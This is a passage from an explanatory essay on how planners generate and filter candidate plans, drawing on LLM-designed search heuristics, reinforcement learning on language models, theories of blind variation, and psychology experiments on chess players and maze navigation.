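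In Miconic, one of the domains, a lift carries passengers between floors. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate counts two actions for each waiting passenger (boarding and leaving), one for each passenger already aboard, and one for each floor where the lift must still stop. Suppose the lift is on floor 2, one passenger wants to go from floor 1 to floor 4, and another from 4 to 1. The estimate is 4 + 2 = 6, but the real minimum is 7, because the lift has to visit one of the two floors twice. The estimate ignores the order of the stops, so it is again the answer to a relaxed problem. In Sokoban, where a robot pushes boxes around a maze, the estimate treats each box as if the others were not there.

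GPT-5.6 Sol produced a function and a valid proof for each of the 13 domains, at an average cost of $17.30. LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 test tasks, and Scorpion, a leading planner that finds shortest plans with general-purpose estimates, solved 272. Much of the gain came from the Spanner domain, where the new estimate detects when too few spanners remain. Scorpion still solved more tasks in five domains. Three of the 13 domains were new and unpublished, so GPT-5.6 Sol could not have learned their solutions from public data. On those three together, LeanPlan solved 67 tasks and Scorpion 51.

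In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes programs that choose which parts of a problem to keep. A standard method then turns the simplified problems into an estimate that is always admissible, so no separate proof is needed. On several domains, this approach solved as many tasks as the best general-purpose estimates and evaluated each situation much faster.

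Language models have also improved on general-purpose estimates. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite C++ heuristics in a loop like AlphaEvolve's. The best evolved heuristic solved 368 of 720 tasks in domains that the loop had not used, compared with 352 for the strongest of 19 existing heuristics. Although the loop started from a heuristic that gives no guidance, the winner was a variant of FF's. It still ignores delete lists, but adds a penalty when the relaxed plan changes the same thing more than once, which is a sign that the real plan will be harder. Gestrin and Seipp think that the models had memorised FF rather than discovered relaxation independently.

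In all of this work, someone had already written down every action and its effects. A person planning a week has no such list, and part of the difficulty is deciding what the constraints are.

### Reusing the search and its heuristics

A route-finding program is retargetable because it accepts any start and any destination. Wentworth points out that this also lets the program call itself. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle, both smaller problems of the same kind. A program that could only plan trips to Seattle would need a separate method for reaching Sacramento. Retargetability is therefore useful even to a planner with only one final goal, since its subproblems have different goals. A proposal for changing what a trained model aims at also relies on retargetability.

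A planner that often meets the same subproblem can store the answer. Wentworth does not count stored answers as heuristics, because they mostly make a search faster without steering it. Lucius Bushnaq disagreed in the comments, arguing that relaxing a problem and reusing a stored answer both replace a hard problem with a related, easier one, which either has fewer constraints or has an answer the planner already knows. The Logic Theorist provides some support for Bushnaq's view. Without its stored theorems, it failed to prove Theorem 2.12, so the stored theorems must have affected where it searched as well as how fast.

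Wentworth also claims that heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not much on the goal. Fixing the time first is a good way for someone with very little free time to plan a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema, but it doesn't help much with any of them if the person's calendar is empty. Straight-line distance is a reasonable guide for road trips between most pairs of cities. The planner needs to know the destination to calculate the distance, but the rule stays the same.

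One reason Wentworth gives is that different goals in the same environment share constraints. Physical laws, human laws, time and money limit nearly everything a person does, and the same few constraints tend to be taut. *Searching for Search* gives the example of a long-distance trip, which probably involves booking a flight and getting to the airport whatever the destination. Wentworth's other reason is that distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a few summary quantities, so improving those quantities helps with many goals.

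The planning experiments fit this claim, but they test only a narrow version of it. One function for Miconic works for any number of passengers and any destinations, and FF's estimate is informative in some domains but useless in Spanner. However, every goal in Miconic is to deliver passengers, so the experiments do not show whether that function would help with a different goal in the same building, such as saving electricity.

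How well a search heuristic works depends heavily on the environment. Wentworth tried a maze search that always extends the path whose end is closest to the goal in a straight line. It did very well in a maze where Pluto looks for his bone, because the solution was fairly straight. In Pinocchio's maze, where the solution winds about, it explored almost the same paths as a search that always took the rightmost turning. Straight-line distance would probably be a poor guide between most pairs of distant points in that maze, so the failure is consistent with Wentworth's claim.

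The maze at Egeskov castle in Denmark is a harder case for the claim. According to a reader of the maze post, visitors who always choose the path that seems to lead towards the goal walk in a loop for ever, and the best rule is to choose the path that seems to lead away from it. A* would not get stuck, because it returns to a place only after finding a shorter way to reach it, but its estimate would make it explore many useless paths first. If the maze was designed to mislead people looking for one particular spot, the usual rule might still work well for reaching other parts of it, so the value of the heuristic would depend on the goal after all. The same can happen wherever someone is working against the planner, as in chess, where an opponent sets traps along the most obvious routes to a win.

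## The argument against the model, and the reply that babbling remains inside every planner

The grocery trip and the mazes suggest an argument against babble and prune as an account of how capable planners work:

1. In realistic problems, good plans make up a tiny share of the plan space.
2. The average number of candidates that a blind generator needs is one divided by that share.
3. Capable planners find good plans after considering only a few whole ones.
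4. So most of their efficiency comes from something other than generating whole plans and filtering them.

### Testing the premises

How rare good plans are depends on the problem and on how good a plan has to be. The grocery trip had 5,880 possible plans. Suppose two time slots are usable, three stores are close enough in each, and any of the five driving routes will do. Then 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 plans work, or one in 196. Adding more detail doesn't always make good plans rarer. If the shopper can also park in any of four spaces, the total number of plans and the number of good ones both quadruple. Good plans become extremely rare only when many details have to be right together, as in a long proof. The first premise is therefore true of hard problems, but many everyday problems are much easier.

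The arithmetic in the second premise is correct for candidates drawn at random, but later rounds of the loop are not random draws. Cziko (1995), in *Universal Selection Theory*, gives the example of a farmer looking for the best amount of fertiliser. The crop yield rises with more fertiliser and then falls, so each trial shows where to look next. A farmer who could measure yields exactly and kept narrowing the range would find the best of 1,000 amounts in about 15 trials. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a planner that only varies whole plans and keeps the better ones, because such a planner can succeed after a few candidates if its score is informative.

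Researchers can test the third premise by counting the options that people consider. Asking people isn't enough, because they may reject candidates without noticing. The premise fits familiar problems better than new ones. The psychologist Dean Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, gives the example of Thomas Edison's search for a lamp filament. A filament had to meet several requirements at once, and the ones Edison tested often failed at least one, such as durability. Although Edison was a capable planner, he still had to try one filament after another.

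The argument is strongest for hard problems in a familiar field where near misses give little guidance. Even there, it shows only that the planner isn't babbling over whole plans, and it might still be babbling over parts of them.

### Babbling over parts of a plan

Leon Lang raised this possibility in the comments on Wentworth's post. A planner who has decided to look for an open store still has to find one, and Lang asked whether that step usually involves babbling. Lang suggested that a computer showing which stores are open has to search a database of all the options to find them, though this may not feel like babbling to the planner. Lang thought that planners have to babble unless they already have the answer stored in some form.

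Databases often avoid this work. If a database keeps a million stores sorted by closing time, a computer can find the first one that closes after nine with about 20 comparisons. But a program first had to read every record to sort them. Every later customer benefits from that work, so Lang's objection still holds in a weaker form.

Lang's other example was chess. Players sometimes come up with possible moves, evaluate them and explore the best ones further. They can also start from an aim, such as capturing the queen, and consider only moves that serve it. Lang remembered the former world champion Magnus Carlsen saying in an interview that he searches fairly exhaustively in some positions, and that this takes effort.

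Wentworth replied that babbling is fine for a subproblem with few dimensions, because it takes many attempts only when solutions are rare. On this view, most of the work in planning is cutting a big problem into small ones.

The grocery trip shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the shopper guesses the time slot, store and route separately, each at random. Two of the week's 98 hourly slots are usable, so finding one takes 49 guesses on average. Finding a store that is close enough takes another four, and the first route guessed will do. That makes 54 guesses, compared with 196 when guessing whole plans. Checking the calendar first leaves only six slots to guess from.

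| How the shopper guesses | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|
| Whole plans | 196 |
| Whole plans that fit the calendar | 12 |
| A time, then a store, then a route | 54 |
| The same, with times taken from the calendar | 8 |

The shopper babbles in all four cases, so Lang is right that babbling can remain after the problem shrinks. But babbling doesn't explain why one case takes eight guesses and another takes 196. In this example the calendar accounts for most of the difference, and it helps even someone who guesses whole plans. Splitting the problem matters more when a plan has more parts.

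This suggests a way to test whether babbling accounts for most of a planner's success or is only one part of the process. One can replace another component with blind guessing and count how many more candidates the planner needs. Newell, Shaw and Simon did something similar when they erased the Logic Theorist's stored theorems and found that it could no longer prove Theorem 2.12.

### Campbell's theory

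Donald Campbell made a much broader claim for babbling in 1960. Campbell's theory of blind variation and selective retention has three parts:

1. Every genuine gain in knowledge, and every improvement in how well a system fits its environment, depends on blind variation and selective retention.
2. Many processes shorten the search, but they do so by using knowledge of the environment that blind variation and selective retention originally produced.
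3. These shortcuts also contain some blind variation and selective retention of their own, which replaces physical exploration or the life and death of organisms.

A road map is an example of such a shortcut. Travellers once had to find out where the roads went by following them, including the ones that led nowhere. A driver with a map can try several routes on paper. If Campbell is right, earlier babbling produced the constraints and heuristics, so they are not an alternative to babbling.

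The second claim is about where a heuristic came from, so it can be true without affecting the argument against the model, which is about what a planner does now. A heuristic that took a thousand failures to discover still saves its users from repeating them.

The third claim does conflict with the argument. Even Cziko, a sympathetic reader, thinks Campbell goes too far if the claim is that every process that produces a good fit must itself work by selection. For example, someone can push a blank key into a lock and use the marks the lock leaves on it to cut a key that fits, without making many keys and discarding most of them. Cziko also makes an exception for backpropagation, because it calculates how to improve a neural network instead of trying random changes. A network can still get stuck at a poor solution, and one way to escape is to start again from new random settings, which brings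 back some blind variation. Cziko also believes that any process of this kind must originally have arisen through selection, so the second claim still stands.

Campbell argued that anyone who goes beyond existing knowledge has to fumble in the dark. Put that way, the claim is nearly true by definition, since nobody can already know what they have yet to discover. Cziko accepts that the theory can be stated in a way that makes it empty, but thinks the claim that all gains in knowledge come from such fumbling could be false. In a different world, for instance, people might gain knowledge through prayer.

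### Simonton's defence and its critics

Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggested that the dispute over Campbell's theory had lasted more than fifty years because neither side had defined "creativity" or "blindness". The definitions in Simonton's 2022 article use three numbers between 0 and 1. For a particular person and idea, *p* is the initial probability of coming up with the idea, *u* is how useful it turns out to be, and *v* is how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. Then:

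creativity = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

sightedness = *p* × *u* × *v*

An idea is blind to the extent that *v* is close to zero. Someone solving a quadratic equation thinks of the standard formula at once, and it works, as they knew it would. All three numbers are 1, so sightedness is 1 and creativity is 0. An unlikely idea that proves very useful, but that the person only half expected to work, might have *p* = 0.1, *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.5, which gives a creativity of about 0.41 and a sightedness of about 0.05.

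Blind ideas need not be random, since a systematic search is also blind if the searcher doesn't know which option will work. For example, when James Watson was working out how the four bases of DNA pair up, Watson knew that one of four possible arrangements had to be right. Each had a *v* of about 0.25, which counts as fairly blind. Simonton admits to wrongly equating blindness with randomness in earlier work, and to wrongly presenting Campbell's theory as a form of Darwinism.

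This example shows that the theory implies little about the amount of search. Watson had only four arrangements to test because earlier knowledge had ruled out nearly everything else. His last step can be blind in Simonton's sense even if most of the efficiency came from that knowledge.

The theory also depends heavily on its definitions. The formula for creativity includes (1 − *v*), so a highly creative idea has to be fairly blind. Anyone who thinks that a fully foreseen idea can be creative will reject the formula. Without it, the theory is left with the sensible point that people have to test ideas whose value they can't predict, which doesn't establish how many they have to test.

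Simonton makes some predictions that could fail. His theory predicts that creative people will produce many ideas that prove useless, and will sometimes return to ideas they had set aside. If highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first try, the theory would be false as a general account of exceptional creativity. Testing this would take a large, representative set of well-documented cases. Simonton accepts that studies of single cases can only illustrate the theory.

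One of those studies used the 45 sketches that Picasso numbered and dated while preparing to paint *Guernica*. *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity* (Gabora, 2011) describes how Simonton separated the sketches into 79 images of individual figures and asked people to put them in the order that best showed progress towards the finished painting. People largely agreed on the order, which suggested that Picasso had not moved steadily towards the final version. One unused sketch shows a mother carrying her dead child up a ladder.

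Gabora argues that an artist who switches from one part of a painting to another can appear to be going backwards. An abandoned sketch may also have changed the artist's idea of the whole painting, and so helped produce the final version. If each sketch changes how the artist judges the next, the sketches aren't competing candidates judged by the same standard.

Gabora's broader objection is that selection explains a result only if the variations are close to random. If expertise influences which ideas come to mind, expertise explains the result instead. Gabora argues that creative minds work by "generating few possibilities intelligently", basing this on a theory of how memory stores and retrieves related items, not on a count of the possibilities that people generate.

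This is too strict as a way of assigning credit. Checking the calendar raises a random shopping plan's chance of working from one in 196 to one in 12, and filtering then finds a plan that works. Both steps contribute, and we can measure how much. Simonton makes a similar reply to critics such as the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner, who treat blindness as all or nothing. He argues that it is a matter of degree. For example, an idea with *p* = 0.5, *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.5 scores 0.25 for both creativity and sightedness.

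### When the generator learns from the filter

Some readers of alkjash's posts doubted that babbling and pruning are separate. One pointed out that any search through a space as large as all possible sentences will look somewhat random to someone who doesn't understand how the search works. Another argued that babbling can't be random, because random thoughts would almost never pass the filter. This reader suggested that the generator matches patterns and learns from whatever the filter accepts.

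Participants in the discussion roughly agreed that useful filters eventually become part of the generator. A practised speaker no longer has to reject clumsy sentences, because they seldom come to mind. Here the change comes from practice, whereas Bennett and Dietterich had described programmers who moved tests into the generator by hand.

AI developers train language models in a similar way, using *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program checks each one. Training then makes answers like those that passed more likely and those like the ones that failed less likely, so the filter gradually changes what the generator produces.

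Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested what this training adds by comparing trained models with the *base models* they started from. They drew up to 1,024 answers to each problem. If training taught a model to solve new kinds of problem, it should stay ahead of its base model no matter how many answers each gives.

In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on 2,000 hard mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. The table shows the percentage of problems for which at least one answer was correct.

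| Training steps | Training problems, 1 answer | Training problems, 256 answers | New problems, 1 answer | New problems, 256 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the chance that a single answer to a new problem was correct. With 256 answers, however, the trained model solved fewer problems than the base model. In a similar comparison on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, a trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but missed four that its starting model had solved.

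Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes correct answers easier to draw but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained by *distillation*, which means learning from the written reasoning of a stronger model, did better than its base model however many answers each gave.

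Their explanation is that the space of possible answers is too large for a model to explore from scratch. A model that wrote words at random would practically never receive a reward, so it would have nothing to learn from. *Pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, makes the search possible by supplying reasonable answers. But it also limits the search, because answers that differ greatly from what the pretrained model would write usually fail, and training on rewards then makes them even less likely.

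### How strong the evidence is

The loss of coverage is less consistent than Yue and colleagues suggest. They compared six training algorithms on MATH500, another set of problems, and with 256 answers all six scored slightly higher than the base model (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). The clearest decline in their figures comes with longer training.

Whether an answer was already available to the base model also depends on how many samples someone is willing to draw. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random words would eventually form a correct solution. If training raised the chance of solving a problem from one in a billion to one in two, it would make the solution practical to obtain, even though the base model could already produce it in principle. Their result is interesting because the base models succeeded within a few hundred or a thousand samples, which is few enough to draw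 and check in practice.

Researchers at Nvidia disputed the conclusion later in 2025. They trained a small model for much longer, on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems its base model never solved, however many answers they drew. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training could do this. They used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so their results are weak evidence about today's leading models.

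### What is left for the filter to do

Both sides agree that the generator does most of the selecting. Suppose a model chooses from 100,000 tokens and writes answers 1,000 tokens long. It could write 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different answers, and picking tokens at random would practically never produce a correct solution to a competition problem. If a base model solves the problem once in 256 tries, filtering only has to narrow the possibilities by a further factor of 256, or eight bits. If training raises the chance to one in four, filtering only has to supply two bits.

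Babble and prune still describes those last few bits accurately, and it explains how training can improve a model's first answer while making its two-hundredth less useful. But it doesn't explain the base model's ability to produce reasonable answers, which comes mainly from pretraining by gradient descent. Campbell could reply that the people who wrote the training text learned much of what they knew by trial and error. That may be true, but the model doesn't repeat their failures each time it answers a question.

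Counting finished answers can also miss babbling within them. Yue and colleagues quote a base model's answer to a question about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the listed items. The model's first attempt gives a negative number of residents, so it starts again. Its second leads to the equation 900 = 1924, which it also rejects. Its third gives 73, the correct answer.

Yue and colleagues present this as an example of correct reasoning, but the third attempt contains two arithmetic mistakes. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905, which cancels out the first mistake. A program that checked only the final answer would count this as one successful candidate, although the model had made three attempts and the last succeeded partly by luck.

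## How many options people consider when they plan

A language model that makes several attempts in one answer writes them all down, but psychologists have to count people's options indirectly. They ask people to think aloud or to list the options that come to mind, or they adjust a computer model until it makes the same choices as people. The counts range from two or three options to several hundred.

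### Chess players thinking aloud

Much of the evidence comes from chess, where a candidate is a first move, together with whatever replies the player imagines.

In the classic experiment, described in *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978, translated from a 1946 Dutch book), the psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players a position and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. Five were grandmasters and five were experts, the rank below master. On average, the grandmasters considered 4.2 first moves and the experts 3.4. Counting later moves in the lines they calculated, the grandmasters mentioned 35 moves and the experts 31. The deepest lines averaged 6.8 half-moves (moves by one side) for the grandmasters and 6.6 for the experts. Despite these very similar figures, four of the five grandmasters chose a move that would almost certainly have won, and none of the experts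 did.

A chess player usually has 30 to 40 legal moves, and four moves picked at random from 35 would include the best one about 11% of the time. De Groot concluded that grandmasters see at once what matters in a position, so they begin their calculations at a more advanced stage than experts do, and that they do not calculate much more than experts.

The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that de Groot could have missed real differences because he had only five players per group. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) reported results for 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four skill levels, who had thought aloud about the same position as de Groot's players. The table compares the two studies, using Holding's later estimates of the average depths for de Groot's players.

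| Players | First moves considered | Positions mentioned | Average depth in half-moves | Quality of chosen move (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot's grandmasters | 4.2 | 35 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| De Groot's experts | 3.4 | 31 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Swiss masters | 3.2 | 58 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Swiss experts | 4.8 | 58 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Swiss class A | 6.5 | 57 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Swiss class B | 4.8 | 34 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

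The Swiss masters considered the fewest first moves, although only the difference from class A players was statistically reliable. They also returned to the same move more often, following about nine lines of thought on three first moves. That is nearly three lines per move, compared with fewer than two for class B players. Examining a few moves repeatedly does not closely match a process of generating a batch of moves and then filtering it.

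Holding was partly right, because stronger players did look further ahead on average, by about 0.6 half-moves for every 200 points of Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength). But the longest line, 23 half-moves, came from a class A player. Gobet suggests that this player could not judge a position until it was very simple, and so did not know when to stop. A better evaluator can therefore shorten a search as well as improve its result.

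One Swiss expert's transcript shows the generator failing. In 13 minutes the player considered eight first moves and 52 positions. The winning move, capturing a knight with a bishop, was not among the eight, so the player could not have found it by judging those eight better. The player did imagine the same capture several times as a later move in other lines.

Search explains only part of the difference in skill. In the Swiss sample, a player's rating accounted for 29% of the variation in the quality of the chosen move. After Gobet controlled for search depth and the number of positions, the rating still accounted for 18%. Recognising good moves may explain much of the rest, but the experiment did not measure recognition directly.

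Among the strongest players, search may also fall with skill rather than rise. In an experiment by Pertti Saariluoma that Gobet describes, players of about master strength examined an average of 52 positions, while an international master and a grandmaster examined 23. In *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011), 22 players thought aloud about two positions. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than weaker players, but the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

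All these figures count only the moves that players mentioned. Players may reject some moves too quickly to notice, and may leave out others because speech is slow. De Groot found that players often preferred a move without being able to explain why. Thinking aloud therefore shows that strong players consciously examine only a few first moves, but it cannot rule out that they consider many more without being aware of it.

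### What a master sees on the board

De Groot also tested perception by showing players a position for a few seconds and asking them to reconstruct it. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this with a master, a class A player and a beginner. After seeing about 25 pieces in a position from the middle of a real game for five seconds, the master placed about 16 correctly, the class A player eight and the beginner four. When the same pieces stood on random squares, skill made no difference, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

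This fits the idea that strong players store familiar groups of pieces as chunks. Chase and Simon estimated that a master's chunks contain four or five pieces each, because a master can remember 20 pieces but short-term memory has room for only about five chunks. Remembering a particular game did not seem to help. In another test, the master recognised four of nine positions but reconstructed them hardly better than the other five (83% of pieces correct against 79%).

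The experiment had only one player at each level, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Later experiments generally found that stronger players keep a slight advantage even on random boards.

These experiments tested memory and did not require anyone to choose a move. They support de Groot's explanation by showing that masters take in more of a real position at a glance. Chase and Simon suggest that this rapid perception also produces the good moves that a master then examines. They add that players probably cannot observe this process in themselves, so a spoken report would miss it.

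### The first move that comes to mind

Researchers can also ask people to list options in the order they think of them. Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995), in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, found that the first moves players thought of were much better than randomly selected legal moves. A blind generator would do no better on its first try than on any other, so this is direct evidence that people's candidates are well informed from the start.

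The psychologist Markus Raab and others developed a theory called Take-the-First, which holds that experienced people think of good options first, and do well to consider only a few and often to choose the first. In an earlier study of 34 chess players, including grandmasters, players listed about three moves per position. The first was usually the best, and quality fell with each move they added to the list.

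In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with 92 mostly weaker players. For each of four positions, players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to add others, and four minutes to settle on the best. They listed 2.2 moves on average and kept their first choice 37% of the time. This time, the first move was not reliably better than later ones.

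Raab and colleagues interpret the 37% as a sign that players relied on Take-the-First. This is weak support, because someone choosing at random would keep the first of two options half the time and the first of three a third of the time. The theory also implies that better players need fewer options, but higher-rated players in this study tended to list more. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Swiss results, in which masters considered the fewest first moves, because a master may be able to list several good moves on request without normally considering them all.

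Take-the-First describes people generating options and then choosing among them. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (2025) describes a similar process in chess, in which a player generates candidate moves, imagines the replies, evaluates the resulting positions and decides. This is roughly babble and prune, with two or three candidates and a generator trained by years of practice. The best argument against counting it as evidence that the model fits human thought is that the generator, like a trained language model, has already done most of the selecting.

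A trained generator can also make better candidates harder to find. Gobet cites positions in which a player could force checkmate by a familiar route or a shorter, unfamiliar one, and masters usually chose the familiar one. In later experiments, a familiar but inferior solution reduced strong players' success to roughly that of players rated 600 points lower. Once they had seen it, they struggled to think of the better one. A person's candidates are therefore not independent, so the formulas for repeated sampling would overestimate the value of asking someone for a second idea.

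### Cutting off branches after a loss

A planner can also reject a partial plan before finishing it. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) used a game to test whether people do this. The game showed six boxes on a screen. From each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and each move won or lost points. Players had to earn as much as they could in two to eight moves. With eight moves there are 2⁸ = 256 sequences, and a player who rejects one pair of first moves avoids considering the 64 sequences that begin with it.

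Some moves brought a large loss but could be followed by a gain of 140 points. The loss was 140 points for one group, 100 for another and 70 for a third. Players in the first group could always do equally well by another route, so they could ignore everything beyond the loss without lowering their score. In the third group, a player who took the loss and then the gain netted 70 points. Players in this group often did this in short sequences, but in longer ones they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain.

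Huys and colleagues fitted several models to the choices. In 77% of choices, a model that evaluated every sequence to the end gave the higher value to the button the player pressed, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best model reached 91%. It was more likely to stop exploring a branch after a large loss than after any other move, and allowing this separate stopping rate improved the fit even after a penalty for the added complexity. The best model also included a general tendency to stop early and a learned attraction to boxes that had usually paid well, so cutting off branches after large losses does not explain the whole improvement.

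The classic procedure leaves out this kind of pruning, in which the player rejects many complete plans without generating them. People kept applying this crude rule even when it earned them fewer points, which suggests that the large loss itself made them stop looking, whether or not stopping was sensible.

### Planning with a simplified picture

These experiments assume that the planner has the whole problem in mind. Ho and Abel (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, argue that people first form a simplified version of the task, called a construal, and then plan within it. On their account, a good construal includes a detail only if it improves the plan enough to justify the effort of keeping it in mind. Participants planned routes around obstacles in mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported being more aware of obstacles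 that mattered to the route.

Leaving out obstacles is a form of problem relaxation, so Leon Lang's objection that the planner has to know what to leave out applies here too. A maze with ten obstacles has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible construals, one for each set of obstacles the person might include. Planning a route in every construal would take far more work than planning one in the full maze. The account can therefore predict which construal people end up with even if they do not find it by comparing costs and benefits.

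Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a procedure that requires less computation. A person starts imagining what will happen, and the imagined path guides where they look next. If they see an object that matters, they add it to their mental picture and continue. For example, someone walking through a maze might imagine going straight to the exit, notice a wall in the way, add it to the picture and imagine a way around it. They never have to think about obstacles elsewhere in the maze. In simulations, the model included only a small share of the objects but still made useful predictions.

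On this account, the person develops and repairs a single plan. An experimenter who asked only which objects they remembered would not learn whether they had also imagined and discarded several other paths.

### Which subgoals people choose

Wentworth's claim that people plan through bottlenecks was based on examples and introspection. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, tested a related theory on 806 people, using 30 networks of places joined by links. The theory is that people choose subgoals that make planning easier without making the route much worse.

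The choices fitted this theory better than two rival theories of what makes a good subgoal. They fitted even better with a simple rule of choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places. The gap in Pinocchio's wall is an extreme example of such a place. This is good evidence that people divide problems at such places, and it comes from a varied set of networks rather than a few chosen to have obvious bottlenecks.

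It also shows how little a good fit can reveal about the process. Under the theory, the best places to choose are those that reduce the effort of planning, and in most networks many routes pass through these places. A person could pick them because they are busy, without estimating the effort saved. *Learning to Decompose* (2025) notes that people in such experiments usually learn the network beforehand. The results are therefore weak evidence of how someone finds a bottleneck in an unfamiliar problem, which was the main doubt that readers raised about Wentworth's mazes.

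### Looking further ahead with practice

The strongest evidence that skilled people search more comes from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). In the game it studied, two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, each trying to get four in a row. The game has about 12 quadrillion possible positions, enough for players to plan extensively.

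One model plays much as people do. It scores a position by counting features such as three pieces in a row, extends the most promising line, and drops moves that score badly. It sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do. After being fitted to each of 40 players, it predicted 41% of their moves in games not used for fitting. On a half-full board, a random guess would be right about 6% of the time.

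Another 30 people then played five sessions each. According to the model, they looked about one move further ahead in the last session than in the first. Their ratings rose by 90 points. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and fewer oversights for 46. They did not get better at judging which features mattered. The same increase in depth appeared over the first 100 games of 1,000 mobile app users, who also got better at judging features.

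Skill therefore affects how much people search, and de Groot's early figures do not prove otherwise. More search does not always help, however. When van Opheusden and colleagues gave players 20 seconds per move instead of five, the players planned further ahead but played no better, apparently because they overlooked more features.

The result also fits the theory that experts recognise patterns. In a memory test, experienced players were better at reconstructing the features that the model uses to score positions. If they recognise those features faster, they can evaluate more positions in the same time. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, relates it to the debate over whether expertise comes mostly from pattern recognition or from looking ahead. In this game, the two abilities seem to support each other.

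The model builds its plans one move at a time and uses scores to select which line to extend, so it is closer to A* than to the classic loop of generating whole plans and then filtering them. This evidence therefore doesn't show that people use that loop.

Beginners may search much less. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the players. A model that runs a few quick, shallow simulations captured how people played and judged these games. The study compared this model with an expert model that looks about five moves ahead and is based on the four-in-a-row research.

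### Hundreds of positions or a few dozen

To build that expert model, the researchers used the average search size from the four-in-a-row data, which was 636 rounds per move. In each round, the model considered every legal move from one position. Gobet estimated that a chess player can work through perhaps eight positions a minute, and at that rate 636 positions would take about 80 minutes. People choose their four-in-a-row moves in seconds. Four-in-a-row positions are simpler than chess positions, but that can't account for the whole difference.

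Either people evaluate hundreds of positions without being able to report them, or the model evaluates far more positions than people do to arrive at similar moves. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that their model stops searching at random and often continues long after its choice has settled. When they added a rule that stopped the search once the choice was unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell, though it still increased with expertise. The increase with expertise is therefore more trustworthy than the depth estimate itself.

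They also compared the squares the model visited in its search with the squares ten players looked at while thinking, and found an average correlation of 0.54. This makes it more likely that people consider some of the same moves as the model. But people look at promising squares whether or not they are imagining a sequence of moves through them, so the correlation cannot confirm the number of positions people consider.

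*Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* (2026) uses eye movements in a similar way. It compares where people looked on a map before moving with the shortest routes through one, two, three or four goals, and takes the number of goals in the closest match as the depth of the plan. This method always gives a depth between one and four, even for someone who planned in some other way.

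### Deciding when to stop thinking

People adjust their planning to the problem, so it may be wrong to look for a fixed number of options. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), people traced a path on a phone screen to collect gems without visiting any point twice. In some problems they could always go to the nearest gem, while in others this led to a dead end and they had to plan as many as eight gems ahead. Eight gems can be collected in 40,320 different orders. People tended to plan about as far ahead as the problem required. But the study inferred this depth from the paths people took, which don't show how many orders they considered. Someone who plans five gems ahead may have considered one order or twenty.

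People also seem to notice when more thought is worthwhile. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) reports that players spend longer on positions where further calculation is more likely to improve the move. Thinking time indicates how much effort players made but not how many moves they considered, since they could have spent it comparing many moves or checking one carefully.

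In 2022, Frederick Callaway and colleagues observed planning more directly by hiding the rewards on a branching map, so participants had to uncover each one with the mouse before they could take it into account. The experimenters could then see which locations people examined, in what order, and when they stopped. People changed their strategy to suit the rewards, and no single simple rule matched what they did. Van Opheusden and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people's stopping rules are close to the best possible. The method records every location that someone inspects, but uncovering a location takes longer than glancing at it, so people may examine fewer options than they would in their heads.

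## What trained networks do when they plan

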